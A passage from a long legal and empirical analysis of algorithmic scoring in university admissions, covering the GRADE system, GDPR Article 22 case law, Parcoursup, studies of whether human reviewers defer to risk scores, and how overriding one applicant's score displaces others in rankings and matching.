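A full review took about 20 minutes, while reviewers who knew the model's output well could check an application in about four. They looked for information that GRADE didn't take into account, such as publications, awards, the reputation of the letter writers and letters whose text the software had failed to read. The paper's list of what to check doesn't mention the statement of purpose, which the model didn't use either. An applicant could therefore lose her chance of a place without the listed instructions requiring anyone to read her statement.

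If a reviewer checked GRADE's score and agreed with it, the score stood and she could move on. If she disagreed, she had to do a full review and enter her own score. Rejecting a low-scoring applicant therefore took four minutes, while keeping one in consideration took about twenty minutes more.

The committee then re-sorted the files, using human scores where there were any. It gave a second round of reviews to 103 applications that were near the cut-off, or somewhat further from it if a reviewer had clearly disagreed with the model. It settled the final list in a meeting and admitted 92 people.

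Of the 440 files selected by score for only a check, 362 received nothing more, so the other 78 must have had at least one full review. Some reviewers had disagreed with GRADE, some files had probably reached the second round, and some professors had ignored the instructions. So people did overrule the score. The largest disagreements were over applicants whom GRADE rated between 1 and 2 and reviewers rated between 2 and 4, though the committee still rejected many of them.

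This arrangement was fairly careful by the standards of Article 14, because the model was simple, the reviewers knew its main gaps, and each of them could override it. Most applicants still got about four minutes of one professor's time.

### How much reading disappeared

Waters and Miikkulainen report that GRADE cut full reviews per applicant by 71 percent. In 2011 the committee did 1,125 reviews for 545 files, or 2.06 each. In 2013 it did 362 full reviews for 588 files, or 0.62 each, a reduction of about 70 percent. The 2013 count leaves out 150 reviews by committee members who hadn't followed the chair's instructions. With those included, the reduction is 58 percent.

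The paper's other headline figure, a saving of "at least 74%" of reviewing time, is an estimate. Adding 362 full reviews at 20 minutes to 362 checks at 4 minutes gives 145 hours. Waters and Miikkulainen compare this with 549 hours for the old process, assuming that a full review took about 27 minutes without GRADE. The saving falls to about 64% if we count the 150 extra reviews, or if we assume that full reviews also took 20 minutes before GRADE. With both changes, it falls to just over half.

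So 74 percent isn't a minimum, although even half is a large saving. The paper also gives 362 as both the number of full reviews and the number of files that received only a check. This may be a coincidence, but if either number is wrong, both savings change.

These figures cover only 2013. Applications later passed 1,200 a year, according to Inside Higher Ed. Waters and Miikkulainen had suggested that future committees could give only a check to a larger share of files.

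### Was GRADE right?

GRADE correctly predicted 87.1 percent of the committee's 2013 decisions. Waters and Miikkulainen rightly put little weight on this figure, because predicting that every applicant would be rejected would have been correct 84.4 percent of the time. Their better evidence is that GRADE could identify about half of all rejected applicants while wrongly including almost no admitted ones.

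But the committee had already seen the scores, and had spent only a few minutes on most of the files near the bottom. The scores may have caused some of the agreement. The department ran a cleaner trial in 2012, in which reviewers did not see GRADE's output. An application received only one review if that reviewer and GRADE both favoured rejection, which reduced the number of reviews by 24 percent. However, the accuracy figures in the paper come from 2013.

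Waters and Miikkulainen call the 150 unrequested reviews unnecessary because they didn't affect the outcome. That is mild evidence that the short checks missed little, but it would be stronger if those reviewers hadn't also seen the scores.

All of this tests whether GRADE matched the committee. Steve Rolston, who chaired the physics department at the University of Maryland, objected that GRADE had built in whatever bias the committee had in 2013. He also doubted the human check, telling Inside Higher Ed that informing a reviewer that the algorithm had scored an applicant poorly "will inevitably bias the way you look at it". Yasmeen Musthafa, a doctoral student in plasma physics whose posts drew attention to GRADE in late 2020, complained that it left out the personal statements that give marginalised applicants a chance to be heard.

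The developers replied that the model had given gender and ethnic origin zero weight when these were included as inputs. Miikkulainen told The Register's *Uni revealed it killed off its PhD-applicant screening AI* (2020) that reviewers therefore hadn't used them. The zero weights don't show this, because with this kind of penalty they mean that gender added too little once the model had the other inputs, and some of those, such as having attended a women's college, can carry the same information. Manish Raghavan, who was then researching algorithmic bias at Cornell, was surprised that nobody seemed to have audited how scores differed between groups.

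The department and the university gave different reasons for ending GRADE, and both may be true. On 1 December 2020, while Waters and Miikkulainen were presenting GRADE to Maryland's physicists online, the department tweeted that it had phased the system out because it was aware of the potential for bias. The university later said, in a statement Texas Standard printed in full, that changes in data and software had made GRADE hard to maintain.

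The statement also said that GRADE "was never used to make decisions to admit or reject", because at least one faculty member directly evaluated applicants at each stage. European data protection law has a test for such claims.

### When the GDPR treats a decision as automated

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU's data protection authorities give university admissions as an example of a significant effect in their guidelines on automated decisions, which they adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018. Although Article 22 is worded as a right, it works as a prohibition, and applicants don't need to invoke it, as the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) confirmed. (The CJEU is the EU's Court of Justice.)

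An automated decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. In each case, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A public university would normally need a law authorising the decision. Consent is a weak basis because it has to be freely given, and an applicant who refuses may have no other way to apply. The GDPR's preamble also says that such decisions should not concern a child, and many university applicants are 17.

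Most universities would prefer to show that a person decided, but the authorities' guidelines don't let them do this by fabricating human involvement. If an employee routinely applies the computer's result without influencing it, the decision is still solely automated. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

If a European department had used GRADE, its professors would clearly have had the authority and the competence. Their review of the data would be harder to defend, because in a check they looked mainly at information the model lacked and trusted its reading of the grades and letters. The department could argue that the professor and the model had together considered everything. A regulator could answer that the guidelines expect the person to consider everything, and this answer is strongest for the statement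 of purpose, which neither the professor nor the model had to consider.

### When the score is the decision

The guidelines concern the person who acts on a score, while in *OQ v Land Hessen* (SCHUFA) the CJEU looked at the score itself. A woman, OQ, was refused a loan after SCHUFA, the German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

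The Court disagreed, holding that "decision" in Article 22 is broad enough to include calculating a probability about a person. The German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. Because the score played a determining role, calculating it was itself an automated decision.

The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If the bank alone counted as making a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score, and the bank couldn't, because it generally didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

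A university that buys scores from a company running its own scoring service is in much the same position as the bank. The company might then be making automated decisions about applicants. The ruling less clearly covers a university that runs the model itself, because the Court stressed that three parties were involved, whereas here a single organisation holds all the information. An applicant could still rely on the Court's broad definition of a decision.

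It is also unclear how strongly an institution must rely on a score. As the legal commentary site Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the Court took its account of the banks' practice from the German court. The Court didn't say whether, for instance, refusing 80 percent of people with low scores would be enough.

Rejection rates can also mislead. A model like GRADE imitates the committee's decisions, so if it does this well, the committee will reject nearly all low-scoring applicants even without seeing their scores. If an applicant points to the rejection rate, the university can reply that its professors would have rejected the same people anyway. It could support this by having staff read a random sample of low-scoring files with the scores hidden. Without such a check, the university would find it hard to show that its professors were deciding.

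### Parcoursup

France has faced the same problem with software much simpler than GRADE. In 2017 its data protection authority, the CNIL, ordered the higher education ministry to stop deciding on applicants by algorithm alone. The national admissions platform had been using criteria such as home address and the applicant's order of preferences to allocate places automatically on oversubscribed courses that weren't allowed to select by merit.

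Parcoursup replaced that platform in 2018. A committee for each programme now ranks the applicants, and the national system makes offers from these rankings. A committee may start with software that ranks applicants using weights the committee has chosen for grades and other items. The French call such tools "local algorithms".

UNEF, a students' union, wanted universities to disclose them, and the dispute reached France's Constitutional Council. On 3 April 2020, the Council accepted that the law could protect the secrecy of the committees' deliberations. But it required each institution to publish a report after the admissions round on the criteria it had used and, where relevant, how far it had used algorithms to examine applications.

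The Council also rejected the argument that admissions had become fully automated. It reasoned that universities didn't have to use an algorithm, and that a decision couldn't rest exclusively on one because the committee had to assess the applicant's merits.

This describes what the law requires of the committees, but not what they did when they had a few weeks to rank several thousand files. A committee that moved a dozen people near the cut-off and adopted the rest of the computer's list could say that its decisions weren't *exclusively* algorithmic. Under SCHUFA, decided three years later, a court could ask how strongly the committee had relied on the list, and the answer might differ between an applicant in the middle of the list and one of the dozen who were moved.

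If people choose the weights and the French tools only add up the points, the tools most likely aren't AI systems under the AI Act, and Article 14 doesn't apply. But Article 22 of the GDPR covers automated processing of personal data whether or not a machine learned the rule.

### The three uses under Article 22

A university that makes offers to the top 1,000 of 10,000 scored applicants is making automated decisions, even if a dean signs the list, so it needs one of the exceptions. A university that ranks applicants by a plain grade average needs one too, which is why a system like Denmark's grade route needs a basis in law.

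Using the score to choose which files staff read is riskier than it looks, because an applicant whose file nobody opened is rejected on the score alone. Article 22 of the GDPR protects each person from an automated decision about them, so the university can't justify that rejection by showing that people made every offer and spent hours on 3,000 other files. If staff gave the remaining 7,000 a quick look, the outcome depends on whether that look could have changed the decision. Four minutes per file with a list of the model's blind spots might be enough, but twenty seconds to confirm a rejection surely wouldn't be.

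If places run out before staff reach the applicant at position 8,400, it makes no difference to that applicant that the score only set the order of reading. The university could argue that this is all the score did, which may be accurate, but the CJEU rejected a similar argument when it refused to treat SCHUFA's score as a merely preparatory act.

If officers read every file in full with a score beside it, a person is probably deciding. At the American university that Lee and colleagues studied, a higher score barely changed the same applicant's chances of admission, so a court would have trouble finding that officers drew strongly on it. A university whose officers nearly always followed the score couldn't rely on the same conclusion, even if they had opened every file.

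### Getting an explanation

When a decision is automated, Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU explained what this means in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a case in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment.

The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of how the company had actually used her data to reach the result, in a form she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result could be enough. If the company claimed trade secrecy, it had to give the disputed information to the authority or court, which would weigh her interests against the company's.

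GRADE already produced something similar in 2013. It measured each attribute's effect by swapping in other people's values, and it showed reviewers the result. The university declined to tell The Register whether applicants knew that an algorithm had screened them.

Such an explanation would be far more useful to Ana, the applicant whose top marks the tool read as the worst, than a statement that grades weighed heavily. She would learn from it that a better average would have moved her up thousands of places. Because she already has the best possible average, she would know there had been an error.

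She has other rights under the GDPR even if a person made the decision. She can ask for the personal data the university holds on her, which should include her score and her converted average. Since the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, she can also demand that the university correct the conversion. Neither right guarantees her a place, but both add to the rights the AI Act expressly gives her.

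### Where each law requires more

The GDPR is stricter than the AI Act about applications that no one reads. A university can comply with Article 14 of the AI Act without anyone opening Ana's file, but under Article 22 of the GDPR it would need a legal basis for rejecting her automatically, and she could demand that a person look at her case. The GDPR also has no grace period for older systems and no exemption for simple ones.

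The GDPR demands less once a person really decides, because Article 22 and the special duties about automated decisions no longer apply. It doesn't require the university to train the reviewer about automation bias or the vendor to test the tool on foreign transcripts. The AI Act requires such training and testing however much of each application people read, and it also places duties on vendors that only sell software and never handle applicants' data.

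Human review under the GDPR can also come too late to matter. Where a law authorises automated admissions, a person might review a case only after the applicant complains, and most rejected applicants have no reason to suspect a mistake. The AI Act requires the university to monitor the tool whether or not anyone complains.

Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it, in a package separate from the AI amendment that became law in July 2026. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the rewrite would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. The member states' governments have been more cautious, and an April draft described in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) keeps the prohibition.

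The draft's preamble loosens the exception for contracts. An automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. A private university that signs contracts with its students might use this to defend automated rejections, but it would still have to offer human intervention to anyone who asked.

None of this is law yet. The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but talks can't begin until the European Parliament adopts its own (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Parliament is expected to do so in February (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). The current Article 22 will therefore almost certainly govern decisions on students who start in autumn 2027. That admissions round will be over before the AI Act's duties for admissions tools begin in December 2027.

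## Whether reviewers who see a score still judge for themselves

The best evidence that admissions officers can see a score and still decide for themselves comes from an experiment by Lee and colleagues. They used real applications in the 2021–22 admissions cycle to test whether a different score would have changed officers' decisions about the same applicant.

To test whether admissions officers who see a score still judge for themselves, Lee and colleagues used the fact that two equally good models often disagree about the same person. The simplest test would be to show officers falsely low scores for some applicants, but that would mean knowingly harming those applicants.

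### Two models and a coin toss

The researchers trained two models in the same way, Model 1 on data from the 2020–21 admissions cycle and Model 2 on data from that cycle and the one before. Both used school grades, courses, essays, activities and demographic details, but not SAT or ACT scores or recommendation letters. They were about equally accurate on held-out applications, with AUCs of 86.9 and 87.8 percent.

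Both models scored all 19,545 applicants. For each applicant, officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random, and didn't know which model it came from. The models put 14,305 applicants, or 73.2 percent, in different bands on the scale from 1 to 10, so chance decided whether officers saw the higher or the lower score for these applicants. The models disagreed most in the middle of the scale.

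Lee and colleagues call the effect they measured algorithmic sensitivity. For applicants whose two scores differ, it is

AS = E[Y(H) − Y(L)]

H is the higher of an applicant's two scores and L is the lower. Y(H) is 1 if the university would admit the applicant after officers saw H, and 0 if it wouldn't. Y(L) is defined the same way for L, and E is the average over all these applicants. If the university would admit 40 percent of them when officers see the higher score and 30 percent when officers see the lower, AS is the difference, 0.10, or 10 percentage points.

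Nobody can observe both Y(H) and Y(L) for the same applicant, because officers see only one score for each. But chance decided which score they saw, so the two groups of applicants should otherwise be alike on average, and the difference between their admission rates estimates AS.

| Applicants | Number | Admitted, higher score shown | Admitted, lower score shown | Difference in points (standard error) |
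|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 gave the higher score | 7,166 | 4.48% | 4.20% | +0.29 (0.48) |
| Model 2 gave the higher score | 7,139 | 4.27% | 3.71% | +0.56 (0.46) |
| All whose scores differed | 14,305 | about 4.4% | about 4.0% | +0.42 (0.33) |

Showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval about −0.2 to +1.1), which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

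Even an effect of one percentage point would matter to these applicants. Only about 4 percent of them got in, so one more point would raise an applicant's chance by a quarter. Officers saw the higher score for roughly 7,150 people, so an effect of that size would mean about 70 of them got in because of the coin toss. The experiment shows that officers don't follow the score closely, but it doesn't rule out a modest influence.

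### A problem with the larger gaps

If scores swayed officers, a gap of four bands should have a larger effect than a gap of one. Lee and colleagues report that the effects switched between positive and negative as the gap grew, which they take as further evidence that officers weren't swayed.

However, half of the signs in that breakdown appear to be reversed. Among applicants whom Model 1 placed three bands higher than Model 2 did, 5.3 percent got in when officers saw the higher score and 1.6 percent when they saw the lower one. By the paper's definition the effect is +3.7 points, but the paper prints −3.7. The same problem affects the other gap sizes for applicants whom Model 1 scored higher, but not the overall estimate of 0.42.

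The next table corrects the signs and combines the two directions.

| Gap between the scores | Applicants | Effect of showing the higher score, in points (approximate standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 band | 6,375 | −0.5 (0.5) |
| 2 bands | 3,880 | +1.3 (0.7) |
| 3 bands | 2,213 | +2.4 (0.7) |
| 4 bands | 1,156 | +0.4 (1.1) |
| 5 bands | 462 | −4.3 (1.5) |
| 6 bands | 164 | +1.2 (2.1) |

Across all gaps of two to six bands, showing the higher score raised admission from about 3.1 to 4.2 percent, with a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points for the difference. This is weak evidence that scores swayed officers, because the gaps were grouped after the results were known and the five-band result points strongly the other way. Still, officers may have ignored a one-band difference and given some weight to larger ones.

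The same correction applies to the 3,561 applicants whom at least one model put in the top two bands. About 9 percent of them got in, so a score had more chance to affect the outcome. The correction changes the paper's average effect from −0.5 points to +0.5, which is still indistinguishable from zero, with an interval from roughly −1.4 to +2.4.

### What the officers may have been doing

Lee and colleagues say they can't tell whether officers gave the score little weight or took it seriously but discounted small differences. This matters for oversight because officers who discount only small differences could still be misled by a score that is badly wrong. Those who ignore the score aren't affected by its mistakes, but the university then gets little from it.

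Admission rates rose steadily with the score shown, and Lee and colleagues conclude that the scores influenced decisions. The pattern doesn't establish this because, as with GRADE, a model that imitates an office's decisions will tend to match them even if nobody looks at the scores.

The experiment compares one score with another, and no group of officers worked without scores, so it can't show whether having scores at all changed who got in. It also can't detect the effect of mistakes that both models make. If both had read the grades of Ana, the applicant with excellent foreign marks, on the wrong scale, both would have ranked her near the bottom, and the coin toss would have made no difference to her. Two models trained on the same office's past decisions are likely to share many errors.

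Conditions in the office also favoured independent judgement, since officers read every file and no score served as a threshold. The officers seem to have been used to looking past a ranking. *Evaluating a Learned Admission-Prediction Model as a Replacement for Standardized Tests* (Lee, Kizilcec and Joachims, 2023) describes what appears to be the same office two years earlier, when it sorted applications mainly by test scores. Women made up 28.5 percent of the top group but 51.4 percent of the applicants the office admitted.

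Lee and colleagues didn't vary any of these conditions, so they can't say which ones mattered. They also state that their results don't establish that reviewers performed the oversight that policies assume. It would be a mistake to apply the result to a system like GRADE, in which professors spent about four minutes on most files.

### When the score is wrong

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provided a more direct test of whether people notice bad scores. Staff there use a risk score from 1 to 20 to help decide which calls about possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. For some time after the tool's launch in 2016, the software miscalculated some of its inputs and showed staff wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later worked out what the scores should have been.

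Staff were good at noticing scores that were too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of the cases whose correct score was higher and around 30 percent of the others. Among cases that should have carried the tool's strongest warning, they investigated about the same share however low the displayed score was.

Staff were worse at resisting scores that were too high. When a case showed the strongest warning, they needed a supervisor's approval to leave it alone. They were less likely to investigate a family when this warning was false than when it was correct, but they still investigated 57 percent of the cases that showed it by mistake, compared with 66 percent of all cases that showed it.

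De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff did as well as they did because they could look up the original records, which were correct even when the score wasn't, and because they had learned the job before the score existed. Neither explanation has been tested, because the study looks back at an unplanned fault. Most of the errors were also small, and the "correct" score is only a prediction.

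*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) found much worse oversight when people had no such records. In an online experiment, 184 people in Switzerland, many of them students, predicted how American pupils had done in a maths test. They saw a short profile of each pupil and a recommended prediction, which they could change. Another 108 people had to accept the recommendation.

The participants who could change the recommendations did so in 63 percent of cases, so they weren't approving them blindly. But they changed 60 percent of the recommendations with large errors and 64 percent of the rest. Their changes were also smaller when the error was large, at 9.6 percentile points compared with 11.3 for the rest. Their final predictions were off by 18.0 points on average, compared with 17.4 for the group that couldn't intervene.

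It isn't surprising that the participants missed the worst errors, since they had no experience of the task, got no feedback, and saw only the nine facts that the model had used. They corrected large errors less whether the recommendation came from a model or another person, so part of the problem may not be specific to algorithms. The experiment is fair evidence that officers may miss errors when they see a score and the same grades the model saw, but it is much weaker evidence about officers who read essays and letters the model never had.

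### Judging before seeing the score

One possible safeguard is to hide the score until the officer has rated the applicant. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested this order with 150 people who judged mock criminal cases. Each participant read witness statements and saw an assessment that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers made the assessment right in two cases and wrong in the third.

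| | Judged before seeing the AI's assessment | Judged after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgement when the AI was wrong | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Correct in both cases when the AI was right | 35.1% | 63.2% |

Seeing a wrong assessment first made people's judgments much less accurate, but seeing a correct one first improved them by about as much. Hiding a score that is usually right therefore deprives reviewers of help.

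The benefit also shrank once participants saw the wrong assessment. When they had to confirm or change the AI's suggestion, only 43.2 percent of those who had judged first ended up with the correct answer, compared with 34.2 percent of those who had seen the assessment from the start. The difference was too small to rule out chance. A university that hides the score at first would therefore need to keep the officer's original rating and give it some weight. If she can replace it after seeing the score, much of the benefit may disappear.

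A second experiment with 260 people and clearer evidence also found that wrong assessments distorted judgement more when participants saw them first. But the participants were members of the public whose decisions had no consequences. Experienced officers might hold on to their first view more firmly, or they might be too busy to form one properly.

Some laboratory studies may find so little deference because people make their own judgment before they see the algorithm's advice. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in courts, cites an experiment in which people changed their predictions after algorithmic advice in only 7 percent of cases. Agudo and colleagues point out that these people had committed to a prediction before the advice appeared.

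Making people judge everything first can also use up the time a tool saves. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) reports on workshops in which participants oversaw an AI that graded student tests. Most began by grading every test themselves and comparing the results. They exercised independent judgement, but they found the work unpleasant and lost the efficiency gain.

### When a score comes with a recommendation

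The American admissions score didn't tell officers what to do. Courts often use scores that do, and these have a clearer effect on decisions.

In the early 2000s, Virginia introduced risk scores for sentencing people convicted of nonviolent felonies. Defendants who scored below a cutoff were recommended for an alternative to jail or prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared defendants just below the cutoff with those just above it. The two groups are nearly alike, so the comparison resembles the coin toss in admissions. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter.

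Judges still used their own judgement. Fewer than half of the defendants who were recommended for an alternative to incarceration got one. Judges were also lenient with young defendants, whom the tool rated as high risk because young people reoffend more. The gap in incarceration between young and older defendants shifted by 4 percentage points against the young, compared with the 15 points it would have shifted if judges had followed the tool completely.

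Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in the published version, found no detectable gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration. Judges who departed from the score may have been pursuing an aim it left out, since courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. Someone who cares only about predicting crime could still call those departures mistakes. Admissions officers also sometimes pursue aims that a score leaves out.

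A randomised trial in Utah included the comparison that the admissions experiment lacked. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 cases in which judges set bail from paper files, without a hearing. In randomly selected cases, the judge saw a tool's risk score and recommendation. Where the tool recommended release, judges imposed cash bail about 80 percent of the time when they couldn't see the recommendation and about 72 percent of the time when they could.

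The recommendation changed some decisions, and judges still went against it in most of these cases. That is strong evidence that they weren't deferring to it, but it doesn't show they were right. As Imai and colleagues point out, nobody knows what the people given cash bail would have done if a judge had released them without it.

A score probably influences reviewers more when it comes with a recommendation or cutoff than when it is a band from 1 to 10 with no advice. But this comparison is between different professions and institutions, and admissions officers might respond differently from judges. An experiment that showed officers the same score with and without a recommended decision would test this much better.

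### Disagreeing often and still passing on bias

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, ran an experiment to test what happens when a model consistently favours one group, which a coin toss between two similar models can't reveal. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports the results. In summer 2023 the researchers recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who each made twelve choices between two applicants for a job or a loan.

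One group worked without AI. A second got advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and a third got advice from a model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on this model might lead them to discriminate.

Participants didn't follow either model closely. Even when a model rated one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, not automation bias. Participants were no less likely to follow the discriminatory model than the fair one.

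Yet the discriminatory model changed who was chosen. Professionals working without AI somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair model and became a preference for men with the discriminatory one. A small influence can have this effect if it works in the same direction in every decision. EU Policy Lab (2025), summarising the study, concluded that human oversight alone is "insufficient to prevent discrimination".

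For a university, frequent overrides are therefore poor evidence of good oversight. Officers could reject a model's advice almost half the time and still pass on its bias against applicants from certain schools. The overrides may also add new bias, since the professionals' choices partly reflected their stated preferences for certain groups.

The result also suggests that awareness of automation bias, which the AI Act requires of overseers, may not stop them from following a biased model. Participants who used the discriminatory model were warned about that model specifically, not just given general guidance as in a manual, but they followed it as often as the others followed the fair one. The warning may have helped a little, since the experiment had no group that used the discriminatory model without a warning. The task was also artificial. Participants saw six facts about each applicant,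 and some said in interviews that in real work they would look at a person's particular situation.

### Using a score without following it

A trial in an American child-protection agency suggests that reviewers who judge independently can still benefit from a score. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports that staff could consult a risk score from 1 to 20 for some of 4,681 reported families, chosen at random. Looking at the score was voluntary, and staff kept full discretion over which families to investigate.

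When staff had access to the score, hospital admissions of children for injuries fell by 21 percent. Staff investigated more of the children who later turned out to be at risk of harm, although the overall rate of investigation didn't change and they didn't investigate more of the children with high scores.

According to their notes, staff who could see the score talked more about matters it didn't capture, such as the family's structure and what had changed since earlier reports. Grimon and Mills think the score saved staff the work of piecing together a family's history and let them focus more on the current allegation. That explanation is less certain than the fall in injuries, because it rests on a text analysis of the notes.

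This changes how to read the small effect in admissions. A score could help officers decide which questions to ask about a file without making them more likely to admit applicants with higher scores. Algorithmic sensitivity would then be close to zero even though the score was useful. Testing for this would require a group of files without scores and an agreed way to tell whether decisions had improved. Admissions has no measure of improvement as clear as the number of injuries in child protection.

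The agency's staff also worked in teams of about five, with a supervisor, and discussed each family together. Grimon and Mills believe this contributed to the result, but they didn't randomise it. An admissions officer who reads applications alone has no colleagues to correct her.

### How well each condition has been tested

Some conditions go with independent judgement and others with deference, but few researchers have changed one condition while holding the rest fixed.

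| Condition | What it goes with | How far researchers have tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers can check records that the score doesn't reflect | Noticing wrong scores | Real decisions in De-Arteaga and colleagues, but nobody randomised access to the records |
| Reviewers judge before they see the score | Less damage from wrong advice, and less help from correct advice | Randomised by Agudo and colleagues, with members of the public |
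| The score comes with a recommendation | Some deference, with many departures | Real judges in Virginia and Utah, with no version that showed the score alone |
| Reviewers learned the job without the score | Possibly more independence | Suggested by De-Arteaga and colleagues and untested |
| Reviewers discuss cases in a team | Possibly better use of the score | Suggested by Grimon and Mills, who didn't randomise it |
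| Reviewers have a warning about the model's bias | No clear benefit | Gaudeul and colleagues warned everyone who used the biased model |
| Reviewers are short of time | More deference | Earlier studies cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues, none of them in admissions |

Access to other information is probably the best supported of these, because it explains results that otherwise seem to conflict. The child-welfare staff could find out what the score had missed, while the participants in Switzerland had nothing to check it against. Admissions officers who read the whole file are more like the child-welfare staff, while those who see only a score and a summary of grades are more like the participants in Switzerland, even if they have far more experience.

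Time matters just as much in practice, since an officer can't use an essay she has no time to read. Reading time is also the condition a scoring tool is most likely to change. Nobody has repeated the coin-toss experiment in an office that cut its reading time after it began using scores.

Reviewers' behaviour may also change over the years. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) argues against treating a judge's willingness to follow an algorithm as a fixed trait, because it can depend on an experiment's design. In Virginia, judges appeared to use the scores less over time. Admissions officers could instead come to rely on scores more, as those who learned to read files without a score retire and are replaced by people who have never worked without one.

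## Whether one applicant's score can be overridden in a ranking

When an admissions officer decides that a score is wrong and overrides it, she often changes the outcome for two applicants, because the number of places is fixed and one applicant can gain a place only if another loses it. This differs from bail, where a judge who sets aside a recommendation changes one defendant's case. Nielsen and colleagues note briefly in their Danish study that overriding one prediction can affect other applicants' rankings, which makes oversight harder even when people understand the model, but they don't work through an example.

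### Five applicants and three places

A programme has three places and ranks five applicants by predicted chance of completing the degree.

| Rank | Applicant | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ada | 0.82 |
| 2 | Ben | 0.76 |
| 3 | Cleo | 0.71 |
| 4 | Dan | 0.69 |
| 5 | Eve | 0.55 |

An officer opens Dan's file and finds a letter explaining that he was ill for most of a school year, which the model couldn't take into account. She raises his score to 0.78. Dan is now second, Ben third and Cleo fourth. Cleo loses her place, though her score hasn't changed and nobody has opened her file.

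*Selective Verification of Priority Claims in School Choice* (Bansal, Ertemel and colleagues, 2026) proves that this pattern is general. If one applicant moves up and the others keep their order, either the same people get in or the applicant who moved up takes exactly one other person's place. Raising Eve to 0.70 would change nothing, because she would still be fourth. Lowering a score can give someone else a place. If the officer marked Ben down to 0.60, Dan would get in without anyone having read his letter.

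The comparison between Dan and Cleo is also uneven, because his score now reflects his letter while hers reflects only what the model had. Suppose the officer reads Cleo's file too and finds something that raises her score to 0.77. Cleo gets her place back, and Ben, whose file is still unread, loses his with 0.76. To treat them all alike, the officer has to read the file of everyone who might plausibly lose a place.

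### Two programmes

Many countries match applicants to programmes centrally. Denmark uses a variant of deferred acceptance, a procedure that David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. In its basic form, it works like this:

1. Every applicant applies to her first choice.
2. Each programme provisionally keeps its highest-ranked applicants, up to its number of places, and rejects the rest.
3. Each rejected applicant applies to her next choice. That programme compares her with the people it is holding, keeps the best and rejects the others.
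4. When nobody has a new application to make, the provisional places become final.

The acceptance is "deferred" because a programme can revoke it until the last round, as *On the Susceptibility of the Deferred Acceptance Algorithm* (2015) explains. Portugal uses a similar procedure in which the programmes make the offers. According to *Instrumental variables with treatment clusters* (2026), each Portuguese course weights school and exam grades in its own way, so an applicant has a different score for each course.

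Suppose the same five people apply to two universities, City with three places and Coast with one. Eve prefers Coast and the others prefer City. City uses the scores above, while Coast's model ranks Ada first, then Ben, Cleo, Eve and Dan.

Without an override, City keeps Ada, Ben and Cleo. Dan then applies to Coast, which prefers Eve, so he gets no place. If City's officer raises Dan to second, City rejects Cleo, who applies to Coast. Coast ranks Cleo above Eve and rejects Eve. Eve then applies to City, which ranks her last, so she gets no place.

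| Applicant | Without the override | With the override |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | City | City |
| Ben | City | City |
| Cleo | City | Coast |
| Dan | No place | City |
| Eve | Coast | No place |

Eve loses her place at Coast although nobody there changed a score. In a national system the chain can be longer, because each displaced applicant may displace another. An override can also help other applicants. If Dan had held a place at a third university, his move would have freed it for someone else.

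### What "reverse" can mean

The European Commission's text of Article 14 lets human overseers override or reverse an output in "any particular situation". This is easy to apply to loans, because a bank can usually approve one more customer without refusing another. In a ranking, how easily it applies depends on what the output is.

If the output is Dan's score, the officer can replace it and leave Cleo's score alone. If the output is the ranked list, she can't change Dan's position without changing someone else's. If reversing the output means reversing Dan's rejection, she needs an admissions place to give him.

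The first reading is probably the most workable, since Article 14 concerns power over the system and doesn't guarantee anyone a result. But oversight must also aim to minimise risks to fundamental rights, and Cleo has the same rights as Dan. A university that regularly replaced applicants whose applications no one had read with applicants whose applications had been read would find it hard to argue that its oversight protected both groups.

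On any reading, an officer can move any applicant in the ranking before offers go out, but afterwards she has to withdraw Cleo's offer or find a fourth place.

### Reading everyone near the cut-off

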